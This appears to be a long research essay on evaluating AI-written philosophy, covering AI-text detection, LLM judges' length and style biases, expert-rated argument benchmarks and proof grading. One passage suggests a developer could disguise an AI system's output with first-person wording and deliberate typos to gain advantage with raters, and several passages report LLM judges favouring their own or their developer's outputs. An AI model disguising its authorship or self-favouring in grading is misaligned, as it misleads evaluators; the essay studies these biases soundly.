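Readers can sometimes tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text even when it has no label. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four reviewers recognised 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human-written ones. Detection is sometimes much harder. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, includes one in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German academic writing and recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. Neither test used philosophical text.

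Readers who recognise AI prose may also have good reasons to dislike it. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) describes reviewing a computer science paper that was clearly written by an AI. It used long chains of semicolons and dashes, inflated negligible details and left important information to the appendices. Objecting to the dashes is largely a matter of taste, but burying important information makes a paper worse regardless of who wrote it.

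### When the penalty offsets the biases

Because raters can only penalise an answer they suspect, the average cost to AI answers, relative to human ones, is:

cost = penalty × (share of AI answers suspected − share of human answers suspected)

Suppose raters give AI answers 0.5 points more than human answers for length, polish and tone, but deduct one point from any answer they suspect is AI-written. The table applies these invented figures to four situations, two of which use the lecturers' and the physics reviewers' detection rates.

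| Situation | AI answers suspected | Human answers suspected | Cost to AI | Unearned advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Raters detect as well as the lecturers | 57% | 36% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Raters detect as well as the physics reviewers | 79% | 28% | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Raters know the source | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | −0.50 |

When raters guess the source at random, the penalty only adds noise. It takes a point off half the answers of each kind, and a large enough sample averages this out, but the AI's unearned half-point advantage remains. When raters know the source, the penalty more than cancels that advantage and makes the AI look worse than it is.

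The errors in the third row nearly cancel, but this is a coincidence and holds only for the average. Raters score AI answers half a point too low when they recognise them as AI and half a point too high when they don't. A researcher who used these scores to find the system's best arguments would tend to pick the ones that sounded human.

The penalty for suspected AI text can also reduce a particular bias directly, because raters use surface features to recognise AI text. If an extra hundred words adds 0.2 points to a rating but makes raters 10 percentage points more likely to suspect an AI, the one-point penalty lowers the average rating by 0.1. This halves the length bias, but the penalty applies equally to a human philosopher who writes at length.

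Opposing effects of length may have cancelled out in Garcia and colleagues' experiment. Readers were more suspicious of longer answers and agreed less with answers they suspected, yet they did not agree less with longer answers. The data fit two explanations. Suspicion may have lowered agreement, in which case something else about the longer answers, perhaps better reasons or a length bias, must have raised it by a similar amount. Or readers may have become suspicious because they disagreed, in which case no offsetting effect is needed.

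When raters compare two AI systems and find both equally recognisable, the penalty cancels out, and the three biases keep their full effect. If one system is easier to recognise, the other gains an advantage unrelated to the quality of its philosophy. The developer of the less recognisable system could increase that advantage by instructing it to write in the first person and make occasional typing errors.

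### The AI Philosophy Competition

The judges of the AI Philosophy Competition know that AI systems wrote most of every essay, so the problem of detection does not arise. Its organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, invited entrants to submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic, each with a report on how they had produced it. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. The judges are David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and at least nine other philosophers.

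The essays may be much longer than the short answers Garcia and colleagues used. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) reports an email from an AI agent called Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words but lacked the human custodian the rules require for each entry. An essay of that length gives a system ample room to develop an objection, but also to pad it.

If the judges deduct the same amount from every essay because an AI wrote it, the ranking stays the same. Length, polish and tone can still affect which essay wins, although experienced philosophers with time to read closely should be less swayed by them than crowd workers. The format also has no human essays, so the winner could be the best of a weak field. To judge whether it matches human work, readers will have to compare it with papers they know, and any bias against AI authorship will then affect their judgment.

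Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* says the judges are good but lean towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where language models might be expected to do better. Judges in those areas can check a proof or a probability calculation, so presentation has less room to influence the score. A strong essay in formal epistemology, which applies such methods to knowledge and belief, would therefore be relatively trustworthy evidence of AI systems' ability in that field, but weak evidence of how well they argue about what a doctor owes a dying patient.

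The winning essays will also be a selected sample. An entrant could generate a hundred drafts and submit the best three, and much of the philosophical judgment would then be the entrant's own. The reports on how entrants produced their essays could reveal this if they record how many drafts each system wrote and who chose among them.

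## How well language models judge philosophical arguments

One way to test whether LLM judges can score philosophical arguments reliably is to compare their ratings with experts' careful ratings of the same arguments.

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments partly to test how well language models judge philosophical arguments. The 2025 version contains 951 critiques of 442 position texts on ethics, decision theory, politics, AI safety and similar subjects. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six experts gave 1,458 ratings, with Emery Cooper as the main rater.

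Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a benchmark for LLM judges, uses a later, larger version of the same dataset. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) cites the dataset paper as its source for LMCA. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark now has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

### What the experts scored

The experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales: centrality, strength, correctness, clarity, dead weight, single issue and overall quality. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Suppose someone argues that eating meat is wrong both because farm animals suffer and because killing them is wrong in itself. If each reason independently has a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough, the conclusion has a 75% chance of being true. Without the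 first reason, that chance falls to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique of that reason has a centrality of about 0.33.

Strength is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. A critique that halves the probability of the first reason has a strength of 0.5. Multiplying centrality by strength gives about 0.17, the proportion by which the critique should lower a reader's confidence in the conclusion. To reach the overall score, the rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material.

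The rubric has a rule for most of the ways in which wording might affect a score:

| Change to a critique | Effect on centrality × strength | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| A more assertive tone, with the same reasons | None | Correctness may fall if the critique now claims too much |
| Extra objections that fail | Usually none | Correctness falls, and so does the single-issue score |
| Empty phrases | Usually none | Dead weight rises |
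| A wordier explanation of the same point | None | None by default |
| Better writing | None | The overall score may rise slightly, for example from 0.5 to 0.6 |

A critique with one sound argument and nine bad ones therefore gets the same product as the sound argument alone, much as if only the best objection counted. The rater can still lower the overall score for the nine mistakes, but the rubric doesn't specify by how much. It suggests that a perfect refutation might be worth only 0.5 if the critique is unclear, rambling and full of errors, so the penalty for bad writing can be much larger than the bonus for good writing.

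Appeals to authority add nothing to a critique's strength. For example, "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 as a critique of dualism unless it comes with an argument.

Even with these rules, the experts sometimes struggled to decide which points a critique had made. Some model-written critiques made a correct point, apparently by accident, and then gave an example that showed a misunderstanding of it. One expert might give credit for the point while another took the example as proof that the critique never made it. A shorter critique that left out the example might have scored higher.

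### The Aunt Dahlia critique

A judge can go badly wrong under this rubric. In the Aunt Dahlia example, the short critique mistakes a report of Aunt Dahlia's moral belief for a moral claim. The experts gave it between 0 and 0.05 overall, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

In its explanation, the model praised the critique for "recognizing the hidden ought in Premise 1", which was the critique's mistake. It also gave full marks for clarity and for sticking to a single issue, and found no filler. Those three scores may well be right, since a mistaken critique can still have these qualities.

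The critique is too short for length bias to explain its rating. The model evidently accepted a bad argument, which Zhou and colleagues would call a judgment error. The critique's tidy prose may have made its mistake easier to miss, but one rating isn't enough to establish that. A researcher could test this by putting the same mistake into clumsy prose and checking whether the score falls.

### Comparing the judges with the experts

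Cooper and colleagues' main measure compares pairs of critiques of the same position. A judge receives no penalty if it ranks the two critiques as the expert did, a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's scores if it reverses them, and half that difference if it rates them equally. Reversing two critiques that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of 0.02, while reversing the two Aunt Dahlia critiques would add about 0.95. The measure averages these penalties within each position and then across positions.

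These are some of the results for 856 pairs, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.02:

| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

A judge that got every pair backwards would have the maximum loss, about 0.35, and random scores would have about half that. GPT-5's loss was about 23% of the maximum, which is much better than guessing, but it still made some substantial mistakes.

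This measure ignores how generous a judge is overall. Cooper and colleagues had a good reason for ignoring it, because on a simple measure of squared error, only a few of the best models beat a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3. A model could do well just by guessing the average. But ignoring generosity also hides some serious errors. If Claude Opus 4 had given the good Aunt Dahlia critique 0.95, its 0.9 for the bad one would not have counted against it.

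Cooper and colleagues' second measure does take account of the scores themselves. When the expert gives a critique at least 0.5 for clarity, the loss is:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term on the right stands for the absolute difference between the judge's score and the expert's. (For less clear critiques, only the overall and clarity scores count, with equal weight.) The weights add up to 1, so a judge that is off by 0.2 on everything has a loss of 0.2. If the experts gave the bad Aunt Dahlia critique 0 for both the overall score and the product, Claude Opus 4's errors on those two alone would add 0.63 to its loss.

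On this second measure, three human experts came closer to Emery Cooper's first ratings than GPT-5 did:

| Expert | Critiques rated | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alex Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The experts also rated a set of 52 critiques independently, then discussed them for seven or eight hours, after which their ratings were close together. Across the set, each expert's initial ratings differed from the final average by a mean of 0.081 to 0.127, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. This comparison favours the experts because they helped to determine the final average. Even a careful expert's first ratings could be improved, as Emery Cooper's mean difference fell from 0.123 to 0.077 when she double-checked hers before any discussion.

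The experts still disagreed about some critiques after discussing them. One critique responded to the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. It compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. One expert gave this critique 0.35 overall, and the other three gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, which no rule about style could have settled.

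### Extra reasoning and newer models

Extended reasoning barely improved models' judgments in Cooper and colleagues' tests, although it should have helped if their mistakes came from haste. With it switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's ranking loss fell only from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Most differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. Another reason may be that their standard prompt already asked every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning did some reasoning before they answered.

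These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem to do better. In a small evaluation, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a ranking loss of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning and 0.065 without it. GPT-5's 0.080 in the earlier test is only a rough comparison because the critiques were different. Reasoning seems to help more here, although the alternative was to give a number with no reasoning at all.

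LMCA now reports a different figure, which Epoch AI describes as 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. Because experts disagree somewhat, even an ideal judge would probably score about 85.

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that the best models were still well below that ceiling, and loosely estimated that they would start to approach it in about a year. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on their Conceptual Reasoning Index, at 73.6. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and two other benchmarks, on logical consistency and decision theory, make up 20% each. Claude Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, since it would need that much to reach 73.6 even with perfect scores on the other two.

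A high correlation doesn't rule out a considerable style bias. Suppose a judge assesses every argument's quality perfectly, then adds or subtracts points for polish, and suppose polish is unrelated to quality. If the standard deviation of these adjustments is half that of quality, the judge's correlation with true quality is 1 / √(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.89. Its LMCA score would fall only from 85 to about 76.

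Such a bias would matter more if the judge compared two AI systems and one always wrote more polished critiques. The extra points would then all go to that system, and a larger sample wouldn't remove them. Cooper and colleagues' method for scoring new critiques could run into this problem. One model writes a critique of a position, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and some critiques already rated by experts. Cooper and colleagues describe the ratings as fairly accurate, but don't yet include them in the index.

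### Could a judge score well on style alone?

Judges may score better on the dataset by attending to style. Long critiques by Cooper and colleagues are almost always strong, while model-written critiques are disproportionately weak. A judge that recognised who wrote a critique could therefore partly predict the experts' scores without following any argument.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people wrote half the critiques and models wrote the rest, and that half the human critiques but only a tenth of the model-written ones are good. Experts give good critiques 1 and bad ones 0. A judge that only recognises AI prose, giving every human critique 1 and every model-written critique 0, would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the experts, which is an LMCA score of 44.

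Cooper and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their ranking of models broadly matches other rankings, with newer and larger models usually ahead. This is weak reassurance, because more capable models may also be better at recognising style. The results for the weakest judges are perhaps more informative. Saito and colleagues found a large length bias in GPT-3.5, yet a version of that model did little better than random scores here, so a preference for length evidently isn't enough to do well. That preference may have helped with the long human critiques while a preference for chatbot prose hurt the model's performance elsewhere, but the results don't show whether this happened.

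*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests this more directly. Its judge, Qwen 3.6-27B, rated each critique with a single digit and no written reasoning. Among critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower, the untrained judge scored 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. In one set of test critiques, that is about 17 of 58 compared with 4 of 42. After training on expert ratings, the judge scored none of them that high.

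A bias towards fluent or confident prose could explain the difference between the two groups, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* points out that the way the dataset was assembled could also explain it. Judge models had filtered the model-written critiques before they were added to the dataset, so the bad ones that remained were more likely to be the kind that judge models overrate.

Training could also have taught the judge a new shortcut, such as giving low scores to anything that sounds like a chatbot. To check for this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one. Rewording had hardly changed the judge's ratings even before training. This is evidence against a large fluency bias in this judge, since rewording should make some critiques more polished than others.

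The researchers also translated the critiques into Mandarin, which removes nearly every cue that depends on English wording. They had divided the dataset into training and test critiques in five ways, and in two of the five the trained judge did worse on the translations than the untrained one. The training may have been too short. In a follow-up on one division, longer training cut the ranking loss from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin and from 0.111 to 0.053 in English.

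Rewording and translation still leave some shortcuts. A long critique usually stays long, and a list of five objections still has five. The trained judge could also have learned that certain kinds of objection are typical of language models. Removing the model-written critiques would solve part of the problem, and Dhoot and colleagues used a version with 763 human-written critiques of 287 positions. But that leaves out the kind of text that judges will mostly have to score, and a judge could still use length as a clue to which critiques are good.

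Another difficulty is that judges are scored by how well they match the experts' ratings. Cooper and colleagues wrote some of the critiques they rated. If they share a taste for a certain way of arguing, a judge that copies this taste will score better. Their long discussions should have removed many careless errors, but may not have removed a shared bias.

### Judges that accept too many counterexamples

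Even a judge that ranks arguments well may be too lenient. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models propose counterexamples to definitions of twenty concepts, such as friend, game and lying. A model then revised the definition, and the process repeated. For example, one definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. The counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing, and everyone who rated it accepted it.

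Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They accepted 32% on average, while Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between an individual rater and the model, the model accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

The raters also disagreed among themselves. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.10 and 0.38 for pairs of raters, and 0.42 between the model and the majority of raters. The model was therefore reasonably good at telling which counterexamples were better, but it accepted them too readily. LMCA's correlation wouldn't detect this, since general leniency doesn't affect it. A researcher who used the model to count a system's successful counterexamples would report nearly twice as many as the philosophers would.

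The model may have been lenient because it was judging its own work. If it judged a counterexample convincing when writing it, it might well do so again. Presentation could also have affected its judgments, but the experiment didn't vary the wording.

One disputed counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people denied that this was a game. Claude Opus 4.5 counted it as one, and mentioned that developmental psychologists and game theorists do too. Cooper and colleagues' rubric gives no credit for an appeal to authority like this, but it's a little more relevant here, because how people use the word "game" is part of the evidence for what a game is.

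The experiment also offers some evidence about length bias. In chains of fifty revisions by a mixture of models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of their accuracy rose slightly over the first two revisions and then levelled off, while its ratings for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. A judge with a strong length bias would probably have kept raising the accuracy ratings. But if the definitions were getting worse, a length bias could have hidden the decline.

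### Reconstructing moral arguments

Another way to test a model's grasp of philosophical argument is to give it part of an argument and ask for the rest. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. In some questions the model got the premises and had to supply the conclusion, and in others the reverse. One example has two premises: if only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guaranteed a lifetime of pleasant illusions, and refusing isn't irrational. The conclusion is that pleasure isn't the only thing of value in itself.

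Unlike most philosophical tasks, this one has an answer key, although an LLM judge has to decide whether a model's wording matches it. The score combines precision, the share of the model's claims that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key's claims that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models scored only 0.39 to 0.51, partly because they often listed three to six conclusions when the answer key had only one. A model that lists five conclusions, one of them correct, has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is only 0.33.

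Kierans and colleagues then ran follow-up experiments on five newer models. When they told the models how many premises to give, scores on those questions rose considerably, for example from 0.51 to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. That gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the original twelve models. Part of it may come from the hint rather than the model's own ability, since knowing that an argument has exactly three premises makes them easier to find.

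Asking for only the most likely conclusion was riskier, because a model scores nothing if its one guess is wrong. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.67 but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.20. In one version of the task, a short explanation of what counts as an argument raised three models' scores by about 0.07 to 0.11 and left Gemini 3.1 Pro's roughly unchanged.

Removing the encyclopedia passage barely reduced the models' performance and often improved it. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned these well-known arguments, and that the passage sometimes led them to list irrelevant claims. This makes the benchmark a poor test of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar argument.

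All five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 when each had the instructions that suited it best. These figures are too optimistic because the best instructions were chosen after scoring. When every model had the same reasonable instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09. Much of the original difference between models, but probably not all of it, therefore came from how many claims they listed and how they understood the task.

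The judge could also reject a correct answer because of its wording. If the key said that deception and breaking promises are wrong, and a model listed these as two separate claims, the judge could match neither to the key and give the model zero. It agreed only moderately with a human rater (kappa of about 0.52). Kierans and colleagues chose the judge by how well it graded answers from just two models, so it may be less reliable on answers written in other styles. They haven't yet given the questions to human experts, and because the judge rejects some correct answers, even a good philosopher might score well below 1.

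## Philosophy compared with tasks graded by correctness

An AI system's philosophy and science scores are not directly comparable if the science score comes from an answer key and the philosophy score from a judge's impression, because length, polish and tone can raise only the philosophy score.

### How an answer key keeps style out of the score

With an answer key, the score equation becomes much simpler:

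score = 1 if the result is correct, 0 if it isn't

When a task is graded by correctness, the grade doesn't depend directly on length, fluency or confidence, so the weights a, b and c are all zero. Style can still help indirectly, but this isn't bias, because a model that writes out its working may make fewer mistakes.

This works only if the grader compares results and ignores everything else. A program that matches numbers does this automatically, but an LLM judge may not. The judges in Lee and colleagues' study rejected many correct answers that contained hedges, even though they had the reference answers.

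A formal proof checker applies the same treatment to whole arguments. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. If one doesn't, the proof won't compile, however well the accompanying paper explains it.

Bad writing doesn't make a proof incorrect either. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 372 open problems, mostly the work of an unreleased model. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are too hard to solve even approximately. The paper comes with a Lean proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The citations were often irrelevant, and she had to ask an AI model to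 piece together the properties of one component from claims all over the paper.

Readers who had to judge work like this by its prose might have rejected it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee reports that a senior colleague tried to read one of the papers, found it unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin.

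A proof checker leaves people to judge only whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless translation into Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the code covers only a corollary.

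A philosopher could use a proof checker in the same limited way. Lean, for example, could confirm that "the universe has a cause" follows from the premises that everything that begins to exist has a cause and that the universe began to exist. It couldn't settle whether those premises are true, or whether "begins to exist" means the same thing for a universe as for a chair, which are the points philosophers mostly argue about.

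In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that mechanical proof isn't enough, even in mathematics. Nearly fifty years ago, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They regard large numbers of unreadable proofs as pollution, because mathematicians have limited attention. This is a serious objection to the value of such papers, but not a reason to doubt that a checked theorem is true. The objection would be more damaging in philosophy, because readers would gain little from a defence of free will they couldn't follow, while computer scientists could still learn which problems are hard from an unreadable proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

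### A ten-point gap that the scores hide

Suppose an older and a newer model take a science test with an answer key and a philosophy test that a judge marks out of 100. The figures are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science accuracy | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Philosophy score | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Part of the philosophy score from argument quality | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Part of the philosophy score from length and tone | 5 | 15 | 10 |

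The newer model's argument quality rose by only 5 points, while its science accuracy rose by 15. A reader who saw only the top two rows would conclude that it had improved as much at philosophy as at science.

Fairly modest biases could add up to those 10 points. If the judge gives 2 points for every extra hundred words and the newer model writes 300 words more, length accounts for 6. A more assertive tone could add the other 4. In general:

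gain in score = gain in argument quality + change in score inflation

The measured gain is distorted only if the two models' scores are inflated by different amounts. If the older model's answers had been as long and assertive as the newer model's, its score would have been 70, and the measured gain would have been the correct 5 points. Both scores would still have been 15 points too high, which matters when comparing the models with human philosophers.

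The error can also go the other way. Suppose a developer trains a newer model to write briefly, so that the inflation in its score falls from 15 points to 5. If its argument quality rises by 15 points, its score rises by only 5, and philosophy wrongly appears to lag behind science. Someone who knew the judge's weights could subtract the inflation, and regression is one way to estimate those weights.

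Even with an unbiased judge, gains in philosophy scores would be hard to compare with gains in science accuracy. A 15-point gain in science accuracy means 15 more correct answers per hundred, while the meaning of a 15-point gain in philosophy depends on how the judge uses the scale. A researcher could compare each gain with the gap between students and professors on the same test. But the professors' essays may also differ from the students' in length and tone, so the judge's biases could affect that gap too.

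### Proofs without a proof checker

The hidden gap in the example comes from the method of grading, so it could just as easily arise within one subject. Mathematicians, for example, write most of their proofs in ordinary language, which someone then has to read and judge.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff*, gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students that requires full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Experts with olympiad experience marked the proofs, with a maximum total of 42 points. Three LLM judges then graded the same proofs, using the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. These are some of the average totals:

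| Author of the proofs | Experts | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven models | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

As a judge, o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also ranked the models badly wrong, placing QwQ first and DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest total from the experts, ninth. The o4-mini judge was much closer to the experts, but it favoured answers from models made by OpenAI, its own developer, by about 41%.

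Petrov and colleagues suspect that presentation explains part of this. QwQ often wrote simpler proofs, which may have been easier for a judge to follow. o3-mini gave its lowest marks to Grok 3 and Flash-Thinking, which tended to give several solutions at once or set them out chaotically. That would be a fluency bias, but nobody tested it by rewriting the proofs. Judgment error is at least as likely an explanation. A model that scores 0.9 out of 42 on the same problems may miss a flawed step in another model's proof, even with a correct solution for comparison.

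Those models are now old, and AI systems have since gone from failing olympiad problems to proving famous conjectures. But somewhat newer judges could still be far too generous. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade five models' proofs for 272 university-level problems, and compared the experts' grades with those of seven LLM judges. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated average scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%, so it must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs the experts failed.

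Gonzalez and colleagues report that models such as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes rewarded persuasive language that lacked sound logic. One would expect this mistake from a judge of philosophy, but it occurred here in grading proofs, which are either valid or not. The study didn't vary the wording of the proofs, so it doesn't show how much of the inflation came from style.

LLM judges do better on some measures. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with human marks at 0.96 on basic olympiad-style problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But a grader that is too lenient overall can still correlate highly with human marks, and averaging over many proofs hides mistakes on single ones. The paper recommends that humans check individual results.

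A reference solution also seems to make grading easier. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that pass/fail grading with a reference solution doesn't require a strong judge model. Nobody can supply an equivalent for a question such as whether lying to a dying patient is wrong. A sample essay would show only one good way to answer, and a judge that compared other essays with it might penalise them for a different conclusion or style.

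Researchers may want to know whether a correct proof is also a good one. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) treats a proof's quality as separate from its correctness and uses LLM judges for many of its measures, but notes that such judges may have a verbosity bias. This bias could distort mathematics scores on those measures, just as it could distort philosophy scores.

Some philosophical questions also have answers that people can check. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, rejects the idea that philosophy's problems can never be solved. His examples of solvable problems include whether a given argument is valid, whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgment, and what a belief implies. The principle that lying is always wrong is incompatible with the judgment that one may lie to save a life, so a grader can mark the answer "incompatible" as correct regardless of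 how well it is written. A philosophy test made up of such questions would be fairly safe to compare with a science test, though it would leave out much of what philosophers do.

### Style changes in chat, code and mathematics

The best way to compare the effect of style across subjects is to make the same stylistic changes in each. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) did this for reward models in general chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each of its 1,327 items has one good and one bad answer to the same prompt, and each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. Answer keys and software tests had established which of the mathematics and code answers were correct, but the reward models had to judge from the text.

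One question is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave 4.48 to a short answer that correctly says the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong. Adding a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's reward to 4.66. The wrong answer then scored higher than the correct one because the remark raised the reward far more than the error lowered it.

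The reward model with the best overall result, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the better answer this often:

| Which answer had the more elaborate style | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The better answer | 89.0% |
| Neither | 74.7% |
| The worse answer | 46.6% |

The model of pairwise comparisons can roughly estimate the weights behind these figures. If the difference in quality adds 0.98 to D, and the difference in style adds 1.11, adds nothing or subtracts 1.11, the model predicts accuracies of 89%, 73% and 47% respectively. An elaborate style therefore affected the judgments slightly more than a better answer did.

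When the wrong answer was more elaborate, the same reward model was right only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Its overall accuracy was 46.6%, so it must have averaged about 64% in chat and safety. Style therefore misled the reward model most in the two subjects with the clearest right answers. The changes in length were also proportionally smaller in those two subjects. The detailed version of a good answer was about nine times as long as the short one in chat, but only about 1.6 times as long in mathematics.

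The likely reason is that the reward model could easily detect a dangerous reply to a harmful request, but not a small mistake in a calculation. A judge that sees little difference in quality between two answers chooses between them on style. An argument about free will that shifts between two senses of "could have done otherwise" is probably more like the mistaken calculation than the dangerous reply, so style may well have a large effect on how philosophy is judged.

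None of the RM-Bench items is philosophical, though, so this conclusion is extrapolated from other subjects. A direct test would pair philosophical and scientific questions of similar difficulty, rewrite the answers to both in the same ways, and have the same judges score them. Experts would also need to rate the philosophical arguments to confirm that the rewriting hadn't changed their quality. RM-Bench comes fairly close to this design, and researchers still use it to test reward models, as *AdaJudge* (2026) does. RM-Bench's published results for the leading reward models are from 2024, and newer models may be less affected by style.

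### Research ideas have no answer key

Scientists also have to judge work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested whether LLM judges can recognise a novel research question. They reconstructed the research questions of recent computer science papers, then had language models propose five alternative questions from the same background literature.

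LLM judges rated the models' questions as highly novel and preferred them to the authors' questions, especially in side-by-side comparisons. Domain experts preferred the authors' questions and found many of the models' questions narrow, for instance because they followed one earlier paper too closely. The judges often missed this narrowness unless their instructions mentioned it.

The scoring method favored the models because it compared the best of their five questions with a single question from the authors. If all six questions were equally good and the judge's scores varied at random without ties, the best of the five would win five times out of six (about 83%). A high win rate alone therefore doesn't show bias. The experts' opposite preference is the stronger evidence that something is wrong with the judges.

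The judges may have mistaken an unfamiliar combination of topics for an important question. Polish is probably not the main problem here, because Gemini 3.1 Pro worded the reconstructed questions, so language models wrote both sides of the comparison, and the reconstructed questions averaged only about 25 words. Judges of philosophy could also mistake novelty for importance. For example, the question of whether Kant's ethics permits apologising to a corporation may be new, but that doesn't make it promising.

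Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, tried to make research proposals easier to judge by requiring each to state what result would refute it. Four models wrote proposals based on 200 small groups of related papers. Every proposal had the same six parts: a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, a minimal test, a decisive measurement, a result that would support the hypothesis, and one that would refute it. An LLM judge compared 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders. For 250 pairs, it changed its choice when the order was reversed or declared at least one tie.

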